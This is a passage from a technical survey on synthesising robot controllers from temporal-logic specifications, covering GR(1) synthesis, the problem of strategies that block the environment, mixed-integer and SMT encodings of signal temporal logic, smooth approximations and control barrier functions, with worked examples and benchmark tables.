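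Converting a formula into an automaton can take a lot of computation. Tumova and colleagues give the size of the deterministic Rabin automaton as doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed in 1989 that reactive synthesis for full LTL requires at least doubly exponential time in the worst case. For example, 2 to the power 2ⁿ is 256 when n is 3 and about 4.3 billion when n is 5. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016) notes that the time is only polynomial in the number of states of the model, so the formula is usually the first thing to simplify.

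### GR(1): if the assumptions hold, the guarantees hold

Piterman, Pnueli and Sa’ar (2005), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, introduced a fragment of LTL called Generalized Reactivity of rank 1, or GR(1), that avoids the doubly exponential step. A GR(1) specification has the form "assumptions → guarantees". The assumptions describe the environment and the guarantees describe the system, and both sides have the same three parts:

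- A starting condition, which has no temporal operators.
- Step rules of the form G B, where B relates the current step to the next one.
- Recurring goals of the form G F B, where B has no temporal operators.

Step rules can express the map ("from the hall, the robot can only go to A or B or stay"), the closed door and the wet floor. If the door may now stay closed for any length of time but always opens again, the recurring goals for repeated deliveries are

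G F open → (G F a ∧ G F b)

In words, if the door keeps opening, the robot keeps delivering. Kress-Gazit and colleagues applied this form to robots. In their framework, the environment consists of on/off sensor readings, and the robot's propositions say which region it is in and which actions it is performing, such as running a camera. The robot's step rules may refer to the next sensor reading, because the robot senses before it acts. The framework also covers teams whose robots don't have to time their actions together or decide jointly, since each robot can treat the others as part of its environment.

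GR(1) can't express the settle pattern F G p, but Kress-Gazit and colleagues found that most of the specifications they met either fitted the form or could be rewritten to fit it. The single delivery F(a ∧ F b), for example, has to be rewritten. The writer adds propositions for the automaton's states Before A, After A and Delivered, adds step rules that update them, and then requires G F delivered. This means the writer does some of the algorithm's work by hand. *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* warns that such memory variables make specifications long, hard to maintain and easy to get wrong.

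In return, synthesis takes much less computation. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, the later journal version by Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, gives the effort as quadratic in the number of states, counted in symbolic steps that each process a whole set of states at once. But every on/off proposition doubles the number of states. A robot with 12 regions and 10 sensors has 12,288 states, and the square of that is about 151 million. GR(1) removes the explosion that comes from the formula's length, but not the one that comes from the number of propositions.

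### The robot that blocks the door

The formula for repeated deliveries, G F open → (G F a ∧ G F b), is vacuously true if the door eventually stays closed. If the door swings into the hall, a robot can keep it shut by parking against it forever. This makes G F open false, so the robot satisfies the formula without delivering anything.

In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare a formula in which assumptions imply guarantees to a coach's promise to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning or by injuring a player. Likewise, the formula is violated only if the assumptions hold and the guarantees don't.

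Synthesis tools do produce such strategies. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) gave the tool slugs a maze of three columns and two rows, with the rows connected only through the middle column. The robot had to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, under the assumption that a second robot would keep visiting the other two. In the strategy slugs returned, the first robot waits for the second to go up, then moves to the lower left corner and stays there forever. If the second robot doesn't set off at once, the first parks in the middle column instead. Either way, the second robot can't reach both of its corners, so the assumption fails and the specification is true.

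The cause is how the standard algorithm handles waiting. When the door could stay closed for at most one step, the solver could limit the number of moves. With G F open there is no limit, so the algorithm must also accept positions from which the robot may never make progress, as long as the door stays closed forever. This is right for a robot waiting at a closed door, but the same rule accepts a robot that holds the door shut, and the algorithm gives both kinds of position the same rank.

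GR(1) already prevents some of this behaviour. Under its strict reading of "if … then", the system must obey its step rules for as long as the environment obeys its own, so the blocking robot still has to stay off the wet floor. Bloem and colleagues show the limits of this protection with a server that grants requests. They assume that requests keep coming, but that nobody repeats a request before the server grants it. A server that never grants anything makes a second request impossible, so requests cannot keep coming and the assumption fails. This server still loses if each grant is due at the next step, because it misses a deadline before any assumption has failed, but it wins if the grant only has to come eventually.

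### Repairs and what they cost

Requiring the assumptions and the guarantees together would force the robot to ensure that the door keeps opening, which is usually beyond its control.

Another is to restrict the assumptions. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the environment be able to satisfy an assumption whatever the system does. A tool can test this by running synthesis with the roles swapped. Bloem and colleagues consider a test of this kind rather strong. It rejects G F open, for example, since the robot can always block the door. Here the writer can repair the assumption by changing it to

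G F (open ∨ blocked)

where blocked means that the robot is against the door. A robot that blocks the door forever now makes the assumption true and still owes its deliveries. A robot that keeps clear gets the same promise as before. This costs almost nothing to compute, but the writer has to foresee every way in which the robot could interfere. *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes a check that can help with part of this, by finding the positions from which the system can break the environment's step rules. It doesn't change the strategy, and a designer still has to judge whether those positions are a problem.

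One could also compute strategies for both parties at once. Bloem and colleagues point out that the resulting robot might work only with that exact partner, so the partner's programmers couldn't change its behaviour later, even if it still met its specification. Assume-guarantee synthesis adds the stronger requirement that each party meet its own specification alongside any partner that meets the partner's specification. Sometimes no such pair of strategies exists.

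Majumdar and colleagues change the algorithm instead. They require the strategy to be non-conflicting, which means that at every point in a run, the environment must still have some way of fulfilling its recurring goals. No LTL formula can express this, as with the escape-route requirement in the first section, so they add a fourth nested loop to the standard algorithm's three. The number of symbolic steps still grows with the square of the number of states, but the algorithm takes longer in practice, as their maze tests show.

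| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every strategy in the middle column wins by blocking the other robot, which is why these strategies are so small. When the researchers let the other robot jump over the first one, so that blocking no longer worked, the standard strategy for the 3 × 20 maze grew from 64 states to 3,926, compared with 6,000 for the non-conflicting strategy. Most of the non-conflicting strategy's extra size therefore comes from completing the task without blocking. However, the new algorithm was slower, taking 163 seconds on that maze while the standard one took 37.

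The non-conflicting strategy leaves the other robot a way to reach its goals, but possibly only one. In an example from Majumdar and colleagues, the other robot must go back to recharge before it can continue to the upper right corner, and their strategy would block its way back. Their algorithm also covers only GR(1), and they leave full LTL to future work.

A system can also exploit the formula without blocking. Bloem and colleagues describe a flight control system that has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at the same time. If 100 or more arrive, the specification permits the system to stop serving all of them. One response is to synthesise a system that keeps its guarantees through up to k violations of the step rules, provided it has enough time between them to recover. Other methods add recovery moves to a finished strategy or minimise how badly the guarantees fail. All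 these methods widen the range of conditions in which the system behaves well, but each has a limit beyond which it guarantees nothing.

### From moves on a map to motion

A plan such as "go from the hall to B" must still be translated into motor commands. The map is a discrete abstraction, a finite model in which each place stands for a whole region of positions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues build it by dividing the floor into convex polygons and giving each polygon its own proposition. The polygons' boundaries must follow the edges of the labeled areas, because a polygon that is half wet has no single label.

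Dividing a room into smaller cells adds steps to the trace, which can change whether a formula with X holds, as can the choice of trace convention discussed in the first section. Formulas built only from F, G and U are unaffected, because repeating a label doesn't change whether they hold.

A continuous controller then carries out each move. Suppose the hall is a rectangle with x from 0 to 4 and y from 0 to 3, in metres, and its whole right-hand edge opens into B. Let the robot's velocity at each point (x, y) be (1, 1.5 − y) metres per second. The robot moves up at the bottom edge, down at the top edge and right at the left edge, so it can't leave through any of them. Since x grows by 1 metre per second, the robot enters B within 4 seconds from anywhere in the hall. If every move on the map has a controller like this, the continuous motion produces exactly the sequence of cells in the plan.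 Fainekos and colleagues give this kind of guarantee for their method.

The controller above assumes, as Kress-Gazit and colleagues do, that the robot can take any velocity at any moment. A car can't do this. If it enters the hall fast and close to the top edge, it may cross that edge before it can turn, possibly into the wet cell. So from some positions and speeds, the car can't make a move that the map allows.

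Wongpiromsarn and colleagues describe how a similar mismatch can trap a self-driving car. Its planner produced a path with a sharp turn. The steering controller limited how quickly it could steer the wheels at low speed, so the car strayed from the path towards a concrete barrier, and the safety system braked. Braking tightened the steering limit further, and the car could end up stuttering in the middle of an intersection. Each component was simple on its own, and the fault came from some of the parameters chosen for the shape of the planned paths.

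An abstraction can also leave out moves that the robot could make. Plans found in such an abstraction still work, but a failed search no longer proves that the task is impossible.

One way to get a safe plan from an inaccurate map is to treat the map only as a guide. Ho, Ilyes and colleagues (2022), in *Automaton-Guided Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, put a move on their map wherever two regions touch, whether or not the robot can make it. The product with an automaton suggests promising routes. A second planner then follows these suggestions with trajectories that obey the robot's equations of motion, which leaves out the impossible moves. The guarantee therefore applies to the final trajectory, and nobody has to build an accurate map first. The planner samples trajectories at random, so if a solution exists, the chance of finding it approaches 1 as the search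 continues. But a search that stops without a result proves nothing. (Planners of this type often grow a tree of trajectories, and a tree has no loops, so patrols need a version that grows a graph.)

Moves also take time. In the game, the door changed only between moves, but a real door can close while the robot is on its way. The strategy was correct for a robot that crosses the hall instantly. If the door closes during a move, a robot that finishes the move before checking its sensors again will drive into it. Kress-Gazit and colleagues changed how their controllers execute the strategy so that the robot can react to a new sensor reading during a move.

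## Turning a formula into optimisation constraints

The methods in the last section use automata and games to choose moves on a map, which a controller then carries out. A trajectory optimiser chooses the motion directly. It looks for the sequence of positions and control inputs that minimises a quantity such as energy use while satisfying a set of equations and inequalities. The equations of motion and a speed limit already have this form, but "or" and "eventually" don't, because they leave a choice open. For example, the robot may reach the mark at step 3 or at step 5, and no single inequality covers both.

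Variables restricted to 0 or 1 can express such a choice. Writing the constraints by hand is slow and must be redone for each problem. *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Raman, Donzé and colleagues, 2017), which extends a 2014 conference paper, gives rules that let a program write them for any STL formula with linear predicate functions. The rules treat time as a series of steps.

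### The rules

Each basic condition μ(x) ≥ 0 gets a yes/no variable z_k at every step k. An inequality ties it to the state:

μ(x_k) ≥ −M(1 − z_k)

If z_k is 1, the right-hand side is 0 and the condition must hold. If z_k is 0, the right-hand side is −M, where M is a constant so large that μ never falls below −M, so the inequality rules nothing out. This is the big-M method.

Raman and colleagues add a second inequality that forces z_k to be 1 whenever the condition holds. This inequality is unnecessary if "not" applies only to basic conditions in the formula, because leaving a variable at 0 then never helps to satisfy the formula.

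Further inequalities combine these variables according to the structure of the formula:

| Part of the formula | Constraints on its variable z |
|---|---|
| not z₁ | z = 1 − z₁ |
| z₁ and … and z_m | z ≤ each of them, and z ≥ their sum − (m − 1) |
| z₁ or … or z_m | z ≥ each of them, and z ≤ their sum |
| G_[a,b] | the "and" rule, applied to steps a to b |
| F_[a,b] | the "or" rule, applied to steps a to b |
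| the whole formula | z = 1 |

If one part is 1 and the other is 0, the "and" rule gives z ≤ 0 and the "or" rule gives z ≥ 1, as required. "Until" is an "or" over the possible moments of arrival, with an "and" for each moment. Only the variables for basic conditions need to be declared binary, since the inequalities then force the others to 0 or 1. If the equations of motion and the objective are also linear, the result is a mixed-integer linear program, a standard type of problem with many available solvers.

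### A robot with five steps

A robot starts at 0 m, against the end wall of a corridor, and moves at most 1 m per step. It must be within 0.5 m of the 5 m mark at some point in the first five steps, which is F_[0,5](0.5 − |x − 5| ≥ 0). The absolute value isn't linear, but the condition is the same as x ≥ 4.5 and x ≤ 5.5 together, and one variable z_k can control both. With M = 4.5, the full set of constraints is:

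- x₀ = 0
- x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k and −1 ≤ u_k ≤ 1, for k from 0 to 4
- x_k ≥ 0, for k from 0 to 5 (the wall)
- x_k ≥ 4.5 − 4.5(1 − z_k), for k from 0 to 5
- x_k ≤ 5.5 + 4.5(1 − z_k), for k from 0 to 5
- z₀ + z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + z₄ + z₅ ≥ 1
- each z_k is 0 or 1

M = 4.5 is large enough. When z_k = 0, the two goal inequalities become x_k ≥ 0 and x_k ≤ 10. The wall already ensures the first, and the robot can't get beyond 5 m in five steps, so neither excludes a possible trajectory. A smaller M fails because, with M = 4 for example, the inequality for step 0 would require x₀ ≥ 0.5 even when z₀ = 0, which contradicts the starting position. Without the wall, the robot could back up to −5 m, so M would have to be at least 9.5.

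After k steps the robot is at most k metres along. Setting z_k to 1 requires x_k ≥ 4.5, which is possible only at step 5. So z₅ is 1, the other five z values are 0, and the five moves must add up to between 4.5 and 5 m. The solver's choice among these solutions depends on the objective. Minimising the sum of the squared moves gives five moves of 0.9 m, and the robot stops at 4.5 m with no margin. Maximising robustness gives five moves of 1 m, and the robot stops at 5 m with a margin of 0.5 m.

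### How a solver searches, and why M should be small

A computer could try all 64 combinations of six yes/no variables, but it can't try every combination of a thousand. Solvers instead use branch and bound, which begins by letting each z_k take any value between 0 and 1. This relaxed problem is easy to solve, and its minimum is a lower bound on the minimum of the original problem.

Suppose the cost is the distance driven. In the relaxed problem, the robot drives 0.9 m and stops, while the true minimum is 4.5 m. With x_k = 0.9, each of z₁ to z₅ can be 0.2, and they add up to 1, as if being a fifth of the way there at five steps counted as one arrival. The solver then splits the problem in two, fixing z₅ at 1 in one half and at 0 in the other, and relaxes the remaining variables again. The half with z₅ = 1 yields the 4.5 m solution. The half with z₅ = 0 yields low bounds at first, but further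 splitting shows that it contains no solution.

With an M of 5.4 or more, the relaxed problem lets the robot stay at 0 m with all six variables set to one sixth. The bound is then zero and doesn't help the search, so a very large M is safe but slows it down.

Not every formula needs this search. Raman and colleagues prove that formulas built only from linear conditions, "and" and "always" add no choices, so a problem that was a linear program remains one. Staying inside a rectangular room is an example, since the robot must satisfy all four wall inequalities at every step. Staying outside a rectangular obstacle adds a choice at every step, because the robot must be left of it, right of it, above it or below it. Obstacle avoidance can therefore supply most of the yes/no variables.

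Maximising robustness takes more variables than the yes/no encoding, because the solver has to identify the largest or smallest term at each operator. Raman and colleagues compared the two encodings on four formulas over 30 steps, without equations of motion. The robustness encoding produced about two to five times as many constraints, but the solver still took under 0.14 seconds with it on three of the formulas. On the fourth, which nested two "eventually" operators inside another, the solver took 0.2 seconds with the yes/no encoding and 239 seconds with the robustness encoding. They couldn't pinpoint the reason, but such jumps are typical of problems with no known fast general algorithm.

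### Planning again at every step

A plan computed once relies on the model being right. Model predictive control, also called receding-horizon control, corrects for errors as they appear. At each step the controller measures the state, computes the best plan for a fixed number of steps ahead, and carries out only the plan's first step.

The plan has to cover the formula's horizon, which for nested operators is the sum of the intervals' upper ends. For example, G_[0,10] F_[1,6] p, a formula from Raman and colleagues, has a horizon of 10 + 6 = 16.

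The controller also has to keep earlier deadlines when it replans. Suppose a robot must return to its charger at least every five steps, G F_[0,5] charger, and is 3 m away with a speed of 1 m per step. It has two steps to spare, so a valid plan is to wait for two steps and then drive. If the robot waits for one step and then replans with a new five-step deadline, it again has two steps to spare and waits again. Every plan satisfies the formula, but the robot never moves. If the controller keeps the original deadline, four steps remain after the first wait and three after the second, when the robot must drive.

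For a formula G φ, where φ has horizon H, Raman and colleagues have the controller store the last H inputs and require φ to hold from each of those steps and from the present one. Each optimisation covers 2H steps. They prove that if every optimisation has a solution, the resulting endless run satisfies G φ. The proof doesn't show that solutions will continue to exist, and it assumes an exact forecast of outside disturbances over the next 2H steps.

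One test applied the method to the heating and ventilation of a building, using a thermal model fitted to past measurements. The controller planned 12 hours ahead in half-hour steps and minimised the use of conditioned air, subject to a formula requiring a comfortable temperature whenever a room was occupied. Setting up the problem took 4.1 seconds and solving it took 0.15. A program can reuse the set-up, so the method is easily fast enough for half-hour steps. But the controller knew the occupancy in advance, so the formula reduced to one temperature limit for each occupied half-hour. Because it contained no real choices, the short solving time is little evidence of how quickly the method would handle formulas with choices.

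In a second simulation, the controller regulated an electricity grid. Whenever the mismatch between planned and actual generation exceeded a threshold, it had to fall back below it within a set number of seconds. The controller met both deadlines shown, 5 and 10 seconds.

### Fewer yes/no variables

The standard encoding uses one yes/no variable per basic condition per step. Kurtz and Lin (2022), in *Mixed-Integer Programming for Signal Temporal Logic with Fewer Binary Variables*, reduce the number in two ways. They introduce no yes/no variables for "and" and "always", since every part has to hold. For an "or" with N options, they number the options and use yes/no variables as the binary digits of the chosen number. The corridor robot has six possible arrival steps plus a "none of these" option, so three yes/no variables are enough to number all seven.

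For linear systems, their encoding keeps the guarantees of the standard encoding. Any plan it returns satisfies the formula at each time step, it finds a plan whenever one exists, and that plan is the best possible. They tested it on a simulated robot moving in a plane with obstacles, using the commercial solver Gurobi on a laptop.

| Task | Steps | Yes/no variables, standard | Yes/no variables, new | Time, standard (s) | Time, new (s) |
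|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at one of two targets, then goal | 25 | 1,216 | 89 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| | 50 | 2,616 | 166 | 749 | 13.3 |
| Narrow passages | 25 | 624 | 318 | 2.3 | 5.9 |
| | 50 | 1,124 | 619 | 169 | 158 |
| One target from each of five pairs | 25 | 1,144 | 441 | 3.4 | 16.8 |
| | 50 | 2,244 | 846 | over 7,500 | 2,666 |
| Collect keys before doors | 25 | 3,432 | 2,355 | 8.5 | 8.8 |
| | 50 | 11,832 | 8,433 | over 7,500 | 1,392 |

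At 25 steps the standard encoding was faster on three of the four tasks, despite having more variables. Kurtz and Lin suggest that Gurobi uses the extra variables to simplify the problem before it starts searching. When they switched this simplification off for the narrow-passages task, the standard encoding took over an hour and their own took about a minute. At 50 steps their encoding was faster on all four tasks, but two still took 23 and 44 minutes, which is acceptable for a plan made the night before but too slow for a controller that replans at every step.

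### Smooth approximations

Another approach is to drop the yes/no variables and maximise robustness with a gradient-based solver. Such a solver starts from a guess and repeatedly shifts the whole trajectory in the direction that improves the score. The sharp corners of the minimum and maximum in the robustness rules get in the way, but smooth functions can replace them. For the maximum of the margins μ₀, μ₁ and so on, Tumova and colleagues give a weighted average,

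Σ μ_k e^(ημ_k) / Σ e^(ημ_k)

which gives larger margins more weight, and increasingly so as η grows. The corridor run in the section on signal temporal logic scored 0.1 on the goal. Applied to its six goal margins, the formula gives 0.099 with η = 10. With η = 1 it gives −0.43, which wrongly counts a successful run as a failure. The average can never exceed the true maximum, however, so it doesn't count a failure as a success.

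A different smooth maximum, (1/η) log Σ e^(ημ_k), has the opposite fault. With η = 1, it gives the run that stopped at 4.3 m a score of +0.57, which counts as reaching the goal, although the run missed by 0.2 m. This difference between smooth maximums may be why Tumova and colleagues describe smooth methods as sound, meaning that any trajectory they accept satisfies the formula, while Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, write that smooth methods give up soundness. In practice, one can check the finished trajectory by computing its exact robustness.

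Smooth methods handle curved dynamics and many dimensions well, but they aren't complete, meaning they can miss a solution that exists. *Integer-Free Control Synthesis for Signal Temporal Logic via Ranked Implicants* (Bahari Kordabad, Mamduhi and Soudjani, 2026) gives an example. A robot at 0 makes one move of at most 1 m in either direction and must end within 0.5 m of the 2 m mark or within 0.5 m of the −1 m mark. Only the second is reachable. If the solver's first guess is to the right of 0.5 m, the 2 m mark is closer, so every improvement moves the robot further right until it gets stuck at 1 m.

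They show that the same thing happens with an exact reformulation, which replaces the yes/no variables with weights that add up to 1. Even if all the weight starts on the reachable goal, the solver can shift it to the other one during the search. Tumova and colleagues note that smooth methods need a good first guess, often one that already satisfies the formula.

### Trying the choices one at a time

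Bahari Kordabad and colleagues separate the choice of how to satisfy the formula from the planning of the motion. They write the formula out step by step and list its implicants, which are sets of conditions at particular steps that together are enough to satisfy it. The corridor formula has six, one for each possible arrival step. The nested formula G_[0,1] F_[0,2] a, which requires a visit to A in each of two overlapping windows, has three minimal implicants: A at step 1, A at step 2, or A at both step 0 and step 3.

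The method then uses a smooth approximation to compute one reference trajectory and ranks each implicant by its worst margin along that trajectory. Starting with the highest-ranked, it imposes one implicant at a time and solves the resulting ordinary nonlinear problem, which has no discrete choices left, until one succeeds. Errors in the smooth approximation therefore affect only the order of the search.

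Any trajectory the method returns satisfies the formula at the time steps. The method finds a satisfying trajectory if one exists, provided that the nonlinear solver succeeds on every implicant that has a solution, which such solvers can't guarantee in general. The trajectory may not be optimal.

The test used three to eight robots that drive forwards and turn. Each had to stay out of a clearance zone until it registered at one of three charging stations, and then reach a goal within 12 steps, without hitting an obstacle or another robot. With eight robots, each one has 7 possible registration times, 3 stations, 12 arrival times and 8 goals. That gives 2,016 options per robot and about 3 × 10²⁶ combinations for the team. The method generates them only as needed. The baseline, the open-source mixed-integer solver SCIP, ran ten times on each problem with a limit of 10,000 seconds.

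| Robots | Ranked implicants (s) | SCIP runs that found a plan | SCIP, mean time of those runs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16.9 | 10 of 10 | 132 |
| 4 | 13.1 | 10 of 10 | 563 |
| 5 | 64.6 | 9 of 10 | 1,301 |
| 6 | 42.2 | 3 of 10 | 2,098 |
| 7 | 75.8 | 2 of 10 | 6,492 |
| 8 | 134.5 | 1 of 10 | 5,046 |

Bahari Kordabad and colleagues also made ten variants of the eight-robot problem by slightly moving the starts and goals. In five of them the top-ranked implicant was infeasible, but the search never took more than six attempts or 223 seconds.

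### Satisfiability solvers

Smith and Leahy keep the choices but use a different type of solver, a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver. It works on logical formulas whose parts are statements about numbers, and it can handle "or" directly, without yes/no variables and a big M. They use a version of the Z3 solver that also maximises a score. Their method works only on a map of places and travel times, where the variables record which place each robot is at, or that it is travelling between places. A typical task requires a robot with an infrared sensor to spend 2 time units in a green region within the first 5, and a robot with a camera to spend 3 time units in a blue region in every 10, for 100 time units. On such a map, the method offers the same guarantees as mixed-integer programming, but it does not plan the motion between places.

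On randomly generated problems, Z3 was between 50% and 96% faster than SCIP, with the largest gains for few robots and long horizons. Gurobi was faster than Z3. Smith and Leahy attribute this to the maturity of commercial solvers. The counts across 720 runs for each solver are:

| Solver | Found a plan | Proved that none exists | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3 | 138 | 541 | 41 |
| Gurobi | 154 | 541 | 25 |
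| SCIP | 102 | 369 | 249 |

Three quarters of the problems had no solution, so the results mostly measure how fast a solver can prove a task impossible. Gurobi's lead is also a reason for some caution about the results for ranked implicants, where SCIP was the only mixed-integer baseline. However, those problems were nonlinear, and Gurobi's advantage may not carry over to them.

Z3's clearest strength was replanning. Smith and Leahy blocked a connection that the first plan used and asked each solver for a new plan. Z3 usually needed less than half its original solving time, while the mixed-integer solvers had to redo most of their work.

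### Between the steps

As with the corridor run's one-second readings, a trajectory can satisfy a formula at every step and still violate it in between. Optimisation makes such violations more likely, because if a robot can cross a narrow forbidden strip between two steps, driving straight through is often the optimal route that meets the constraints at the steps. "Eventually" has the opposite problem, since a robot that passes through its target between two steps is not counted as having reached it.

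Shorter steps help, but they add yes/no variables. Fainekos and Pappas's remedy, a margin at least as large as the distance the robot can stray between steps, also works, but the margin can be impractically large. *Successive Convexification for Trajectory Optimization with Continuous-time Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic* (Uzun and Açıkmeşe, 2026) gives an example in which an aircraft crosses an area with two forbidden regions, each 3 m wide, in 7 seconds. The optimiser uses only six points in time, 1.4 seconds apart. At the speed limit of 6 m/s, the aircraft could fly 8.4 m between two points and cross a whole region without any point falling inside it. The margin would have to be half that distance, 4.2 m.

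This method adds a variable ξ to the state to track violations over the whole motion. For "stay at least 1 m from the person", the violation is 1 − d when the distance d is below 1 m, and 0 otherwise. ξ starts at zero and grows at a rate equal to the square of the violation. If ξ is still zero at the end, the trajectory never violated the constraint, even between the points. In the corridor example, the possible dip to 0.95 m between two readings would leave ξ at about 0.0001, so the optimiser would have to change the path.

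For "eventually", a similar total grows only while the vehicle is inside the target, so a positive value at the end means the vehicle has visited it. But the total is zero for every trajectory that misses, which gives the solver no direction to improve in. Uzun and Açıkmeşe therefore add a second quantity that shrinks as the trajectory gets closer to the target. It depends on the logarithm of the squared miss, which is undefined when the miss is zero, so they add a small constant to the miss. This constant makes their score slightly inexact, so "eventually" becomes a little too strict and a slight violation of "always" could pass. They recommend a small buffer on critical requirements such as obstacle avoidance. The buffer would be useful even with an exact score, because a tiny violation produces a tiny ξ, which a solver may round to zero.

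The solver handles the resulting problem by successive convexification. It replaces the curved constraints with straight-line approximations around the current trajectory, which gives a convex problem, where any locally best solution is also the best overall. It solves that problem with a penalty for moving far from the current trajectory, then repeats from the result. Under standard assumptions the process converges. However, the solver penalises violations rather than forbidding them, so it can settle on a trajectory that still breaks the formula, and someone has to check the result.

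Four computed flights demonstrate the method. In one, a vehicle visited three targets of 0.5 m radius in 12 seconds, although the optimiser placed only seven points along the whole flight. In another, a quadrotor had to pass through three moving gaps and reach two moving targets, and the optimiser cut the flight time from an initial guess of 10 seconds to 7.3 seconds. Numerical integration still determines the motion between the points, so the guarantee for every moment depends on the accuracy of that calculation and of the aircraft model.

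## Turning a formula into a feedback rule with barrier functions

The optimisers in the last section compute a whole trajectory in advance, and replanning can take minutes, but a robot needs a new command many times a second. Barrier functions give a rule that chooses each command from the current state and time, without computing the rest of the trajectory.

### Staying inside a set

A control barrier function h is non-negative exactly on the allowed set of states. For "stay at least 1 m from the person", h can be the predicate function d − 1, where d is the distance to the person. The controller has to choose commands that satisfy

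dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, such as α(h) = kh for a constant k. On the edge of the set h is 0, so h can't decrease. Further inside, h may decrease, but more slowly the closer the state gets to the edge. With α(h) = kh, h shrinks no faster than an exponential decay, which never reaches zero. A state that starts inside the set therefore stays inside. To count as a control barrier function, h must also leave the robot at least one possible command that satisfies the condition in every allowed state.

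Suppose a robot with a top speed of 1 m/s drives straight towards someone standing still. At speed u, the distance d between them falls at rate u, so the condition becomes u ≤ k(d − 1). With k = 1 per second, the robot may drive at full speed at a distance of 3 m, at 0.5 m/s at 1.5 m and at 0.1 m/s at 1.1 m, and it must stop at 1 m.

Another program, such as a route planner, can propose a command u_ref. The controller then solves a small optimisation problem at each instant:

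minimise (u − u_ref)² subject to u ≤ k(d − 1) and −1 ≤ u ≤ 1

If the planner proposes 1 m/s at 1.5 m from the person, the robot drives at 0.5 m/s. If the planner proposes 0.3 m/s there, the command goes through unchanged. For most robot models the condition is linear in the command, which makes this a quadratic program, a type that standard solvers handle in milliseconds. (*Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (2026) uses barriers to filter the actions of a learning agent.)

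### Adding a deadline

A fixed barrier can enforce "always", but it never makes the robot go anywhere. Lindemann and Dimarogonas (2018), in *Control Barrier Functions for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks*, let the barrier depend on time as well as on the state. The allowed set then shrinks until, at the deadline, it contains only states that satisfy the requirement. The condition gains a term for the change over time:

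(∂b/∂x) · dx/dt + ∂b/∂t ≥ −α(b)

Take a corridor robot that starts at 0 m, has a top speed of 1 m/s and must pass 4.5 m within 5 s, which is F_[0,5](x − 4.5 ≥ 0). One suitable barrier is

b(x, t) = x − 4.5 + (4.5 − 0.9t)

The bracket is an allowance that falls from 4.5 m at the start to zero at 5 s. The whole expression simplifies to x − 0.9t, so a robot that stays inside the set is at least 0.9 m along after 1 s and 4.5 m after 5 s, which satisfies the formula.

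The barrier grows at rate u as the robot moves and falls by 0.9 per second as time passes. The condition is u − 0.9 ≥ −α(b), or

u ≥ 0.9 − α(x − 0.9t)

On the boundary α is 0, so the robot must drive at 0.9 m/s or more, which is within its top speed. With α(b) = b, a robot 0.5 m ahead of the boundary needs only 0.4 m/s, and one 0.9 m ahead may stop for a moment. If no other program requests a movement (u_ref = 0), the robot drives at exactly 0.9 m/s and arrives with no margin. Changing the barrier to x − t raises the required speed to 1 m/s and takes the robot to 5 m, which gives a robustness of 0.5 m. By choosing the allowance, the designer makes some of the decisions that a planner would otherwise make.

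### Several requirements at once

To enforce two requirements together, Lindemann and Dimarogonas combine their barriers into one:

b = −ln(e^(−b₁) + e^(−b₂))

This smooth function, b, is never greater than the smaller of b₁ and b₂, so keeping it non-negative keeps both non-negative. However, it also rules out some states that meet both requirements. For example, if b₁ and b₂ are both 0.5, b is −0.19, and the controller treats the state as forbidden.

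Lindemann and Dimarogonas also switch each barrier off when its time interval ends, because it could otherwise conflict with a later one. For example, a robot might have to come near the origin in the first 15 s and stay near a distant point from 55 s to 60 s. If the first barrier stayed in force, no position would satisfy both barriers at 55 s. Removing a barrier can only enlarge the allowed set, so the switch never leaves the robot outside it.

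They tested the method on five simulated robots with a 90-second formula that included meetings, visits to set places and one robot taking over another's task. Solving the program took 5 ms on average on a modest two-core computer, and the controller ran 100 times a second. This is much faster than the mixed-integer solvers in the last section, but the controller doesn't search, and the designer has to decide in advance when each "eventually" should come true.

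The theory covers "always", "eventually" and "until" applied to basic conditions joined by "and", and it allows conjunctions of such formulas. It excludes "or" and nested temporal operators, so it can't handle the office robot's formula G F_[0,60] kitchen.

It also excludes some simple reach-avoid tasks. In an example from Lindemann and Dimarogonas, a robot must stay at least 15 units from (50, 50) and get within 10 units of (90, 90). At about (38, 38), the obstacle is directly between the robot and the goal, and the two barriers push the robot in opposite directions with equal strength. The combined barrier has no slope there, so no command can increase it, and the quadratic program may have no solution.

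Separate barriers can still conflict, even though they avoid the combined formula. Suppose a person stands at 5.6 m in the corridor. The robot can reach 4.5 m and still be 1.1 m away, so the task is possible. With k = 1 for both barriers, the deadline requires u ≥ 0.9 + 0.9t − x and the clearance requires u ≤ 4.6 − x. After about 4.1 s, no speed satisfies both. Raising k to 9 for the clearance removes the conflict, but it also lets a robot at full speed start slowing down only 11 cm from the clearance limit, and a heavy robot may not be able to brake that quickly.

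In *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* (2025), Liu, Liu and colleagues train a neural network to make such choices. The training score combines the formula's robustness, the feasibility of the barrier conditions and the limits on the commands. They report that the learned controller does significantly better in simulation than controllers with fixed parameters.

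Requirements that apply in sequence need a different technique. Suppose a car is driving at 25 m/s and the limit will drop to 16 m/s. The new limit's barrier, 16 − v, is −9, so the car is outside the set it must soon enter. *Control Barrier Function Contracts for Vehicular Mission Planning* (Waqas, Naik and colleagues, 2022) uses a condition that drives a state into a set within a known time. With one choice of its constants, the car brakes at 3 m/s² at first, then more gently, and reaches 16 m/s after 6 s, so the controller must start applying the condition more than 6 s before the new limit begins.

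### Limited motors and imperfect models

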